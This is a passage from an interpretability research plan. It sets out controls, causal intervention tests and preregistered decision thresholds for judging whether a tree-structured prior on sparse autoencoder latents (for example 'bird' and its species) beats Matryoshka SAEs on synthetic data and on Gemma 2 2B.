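Family size needs a control because it affects the lowest possible score on their earlier, preregistered measure, which was the share of a family's words whose strongest latent was the most common one in that family. If every word has a different strongest latent, a family of four still scores 25%, while a family of ten scores 10%.

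The experiment on real activations also needs a control without a tree. Random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the activations would work, since they contain no hierarchy of features.

### Does the parent affect all its children?

A tree can describe activations well without matching how the network uses them. Suppose a learned tree puts "sparrow", "robin", "eagle" and "penguin" under "bird". Researchers would switch off the "bird" latent on each of these words, then measure how much the probability of "bird" falls when the network completes a sentence about the word's category, and whether the network can still tell the four species apart. If the tree matches the network's use of these features, the probability should fall while the species stay distinguishable. Switching off a child's latent should instead make that species harder to distinguish and leave the probability of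 "bird" largely unchanged. Edits of the same size along an unrelated parent's direction and a random direction would show how much damage any edit does.

The results should appear separately for each child. If the "penguin" latent has absorbed the "bird" direction, the "bird" latent is already off on that word, so switching it off has no effect. If three other children each show an effect of 1, the average is still 0.75, which would hide the failure on "penguin".

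A second version would remove the "bird" direction itself from the activation, whether or not the latent is on. Tests of a child's direction should leave out the part it shares with the parent, as Zhang and colleagues propose. In their experiment, adding the parent direction raised the network's preference for the parent category by 0.052, but removing it lowered the preference by only 0.009. Adding a direction can therefore influence the network strongly even if the network depends on it little in normal use.

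*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* describes a stricter test. It edits a child's representation to replace its parent with another, and the edit succeeds if the network then assigns the new parent a higher probability. The evaluation uses branches absent from training. An equivalent test here would choose the size of the edit using some birds and apply it to others.

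### Deciding the result in advance

With five runs per method, a difference must exceed about 1.5 times the standard deviation between runs to be significant at the 5% level. Runs on *SynthSAEBench* vary little, so very small differences could pass this test, and the rules below also set a minimum useful difference. For feature F1 the minimum is 0.02, about a fifth of the gap between Matryoshka SAEs and supervised probes. The other thresholds are matters of judgement, but researchers should fix them before they see any results.

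| Verdict | Result |
|---|---|
| For the prior | Across the changed trees, link F1 is at least 0.05 higher than for every control except the Matryoshka SAE tuned to the true tree, and feature F1 is no more than 0.02 lower. On treeless data, fewer than 1% of latents get a non-root parent with over 90% probability. In Gemma 2 2B, known links improve, and absorption and the parent intervention are no worse. |
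| Against the prior | It invents more links than this on treeless data, loses more than 0.02 in feature F1, or trails a control by 0.05 in link F1. |
| Tie | The 95% intervals for the differences in link F1 from the best controls lie entirely within ±0.05, and the prior fails no other test. |
| Undecided | Anything else, which calls for more runs. |

If the tree model beats the Matryoshka SAEs but ties with its own flat version, the benefit comes from better inference, not from the tree prior. If the tree model only ties with the Matryoshka SAEs, Matryoshka training is the better choice because it is simpler and needs less computation.

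The first experiment should compare Matryoshka SAEs that use fixed prefixes with ones that use prefixes tuned to each tree, because this doesn't require a tree model. If the fixed-prefix SAEs stay within 0.02 in feature F1 and 0.05 in link F1 of the tuned ones, choosing prefixes by hand barely hurts performance.
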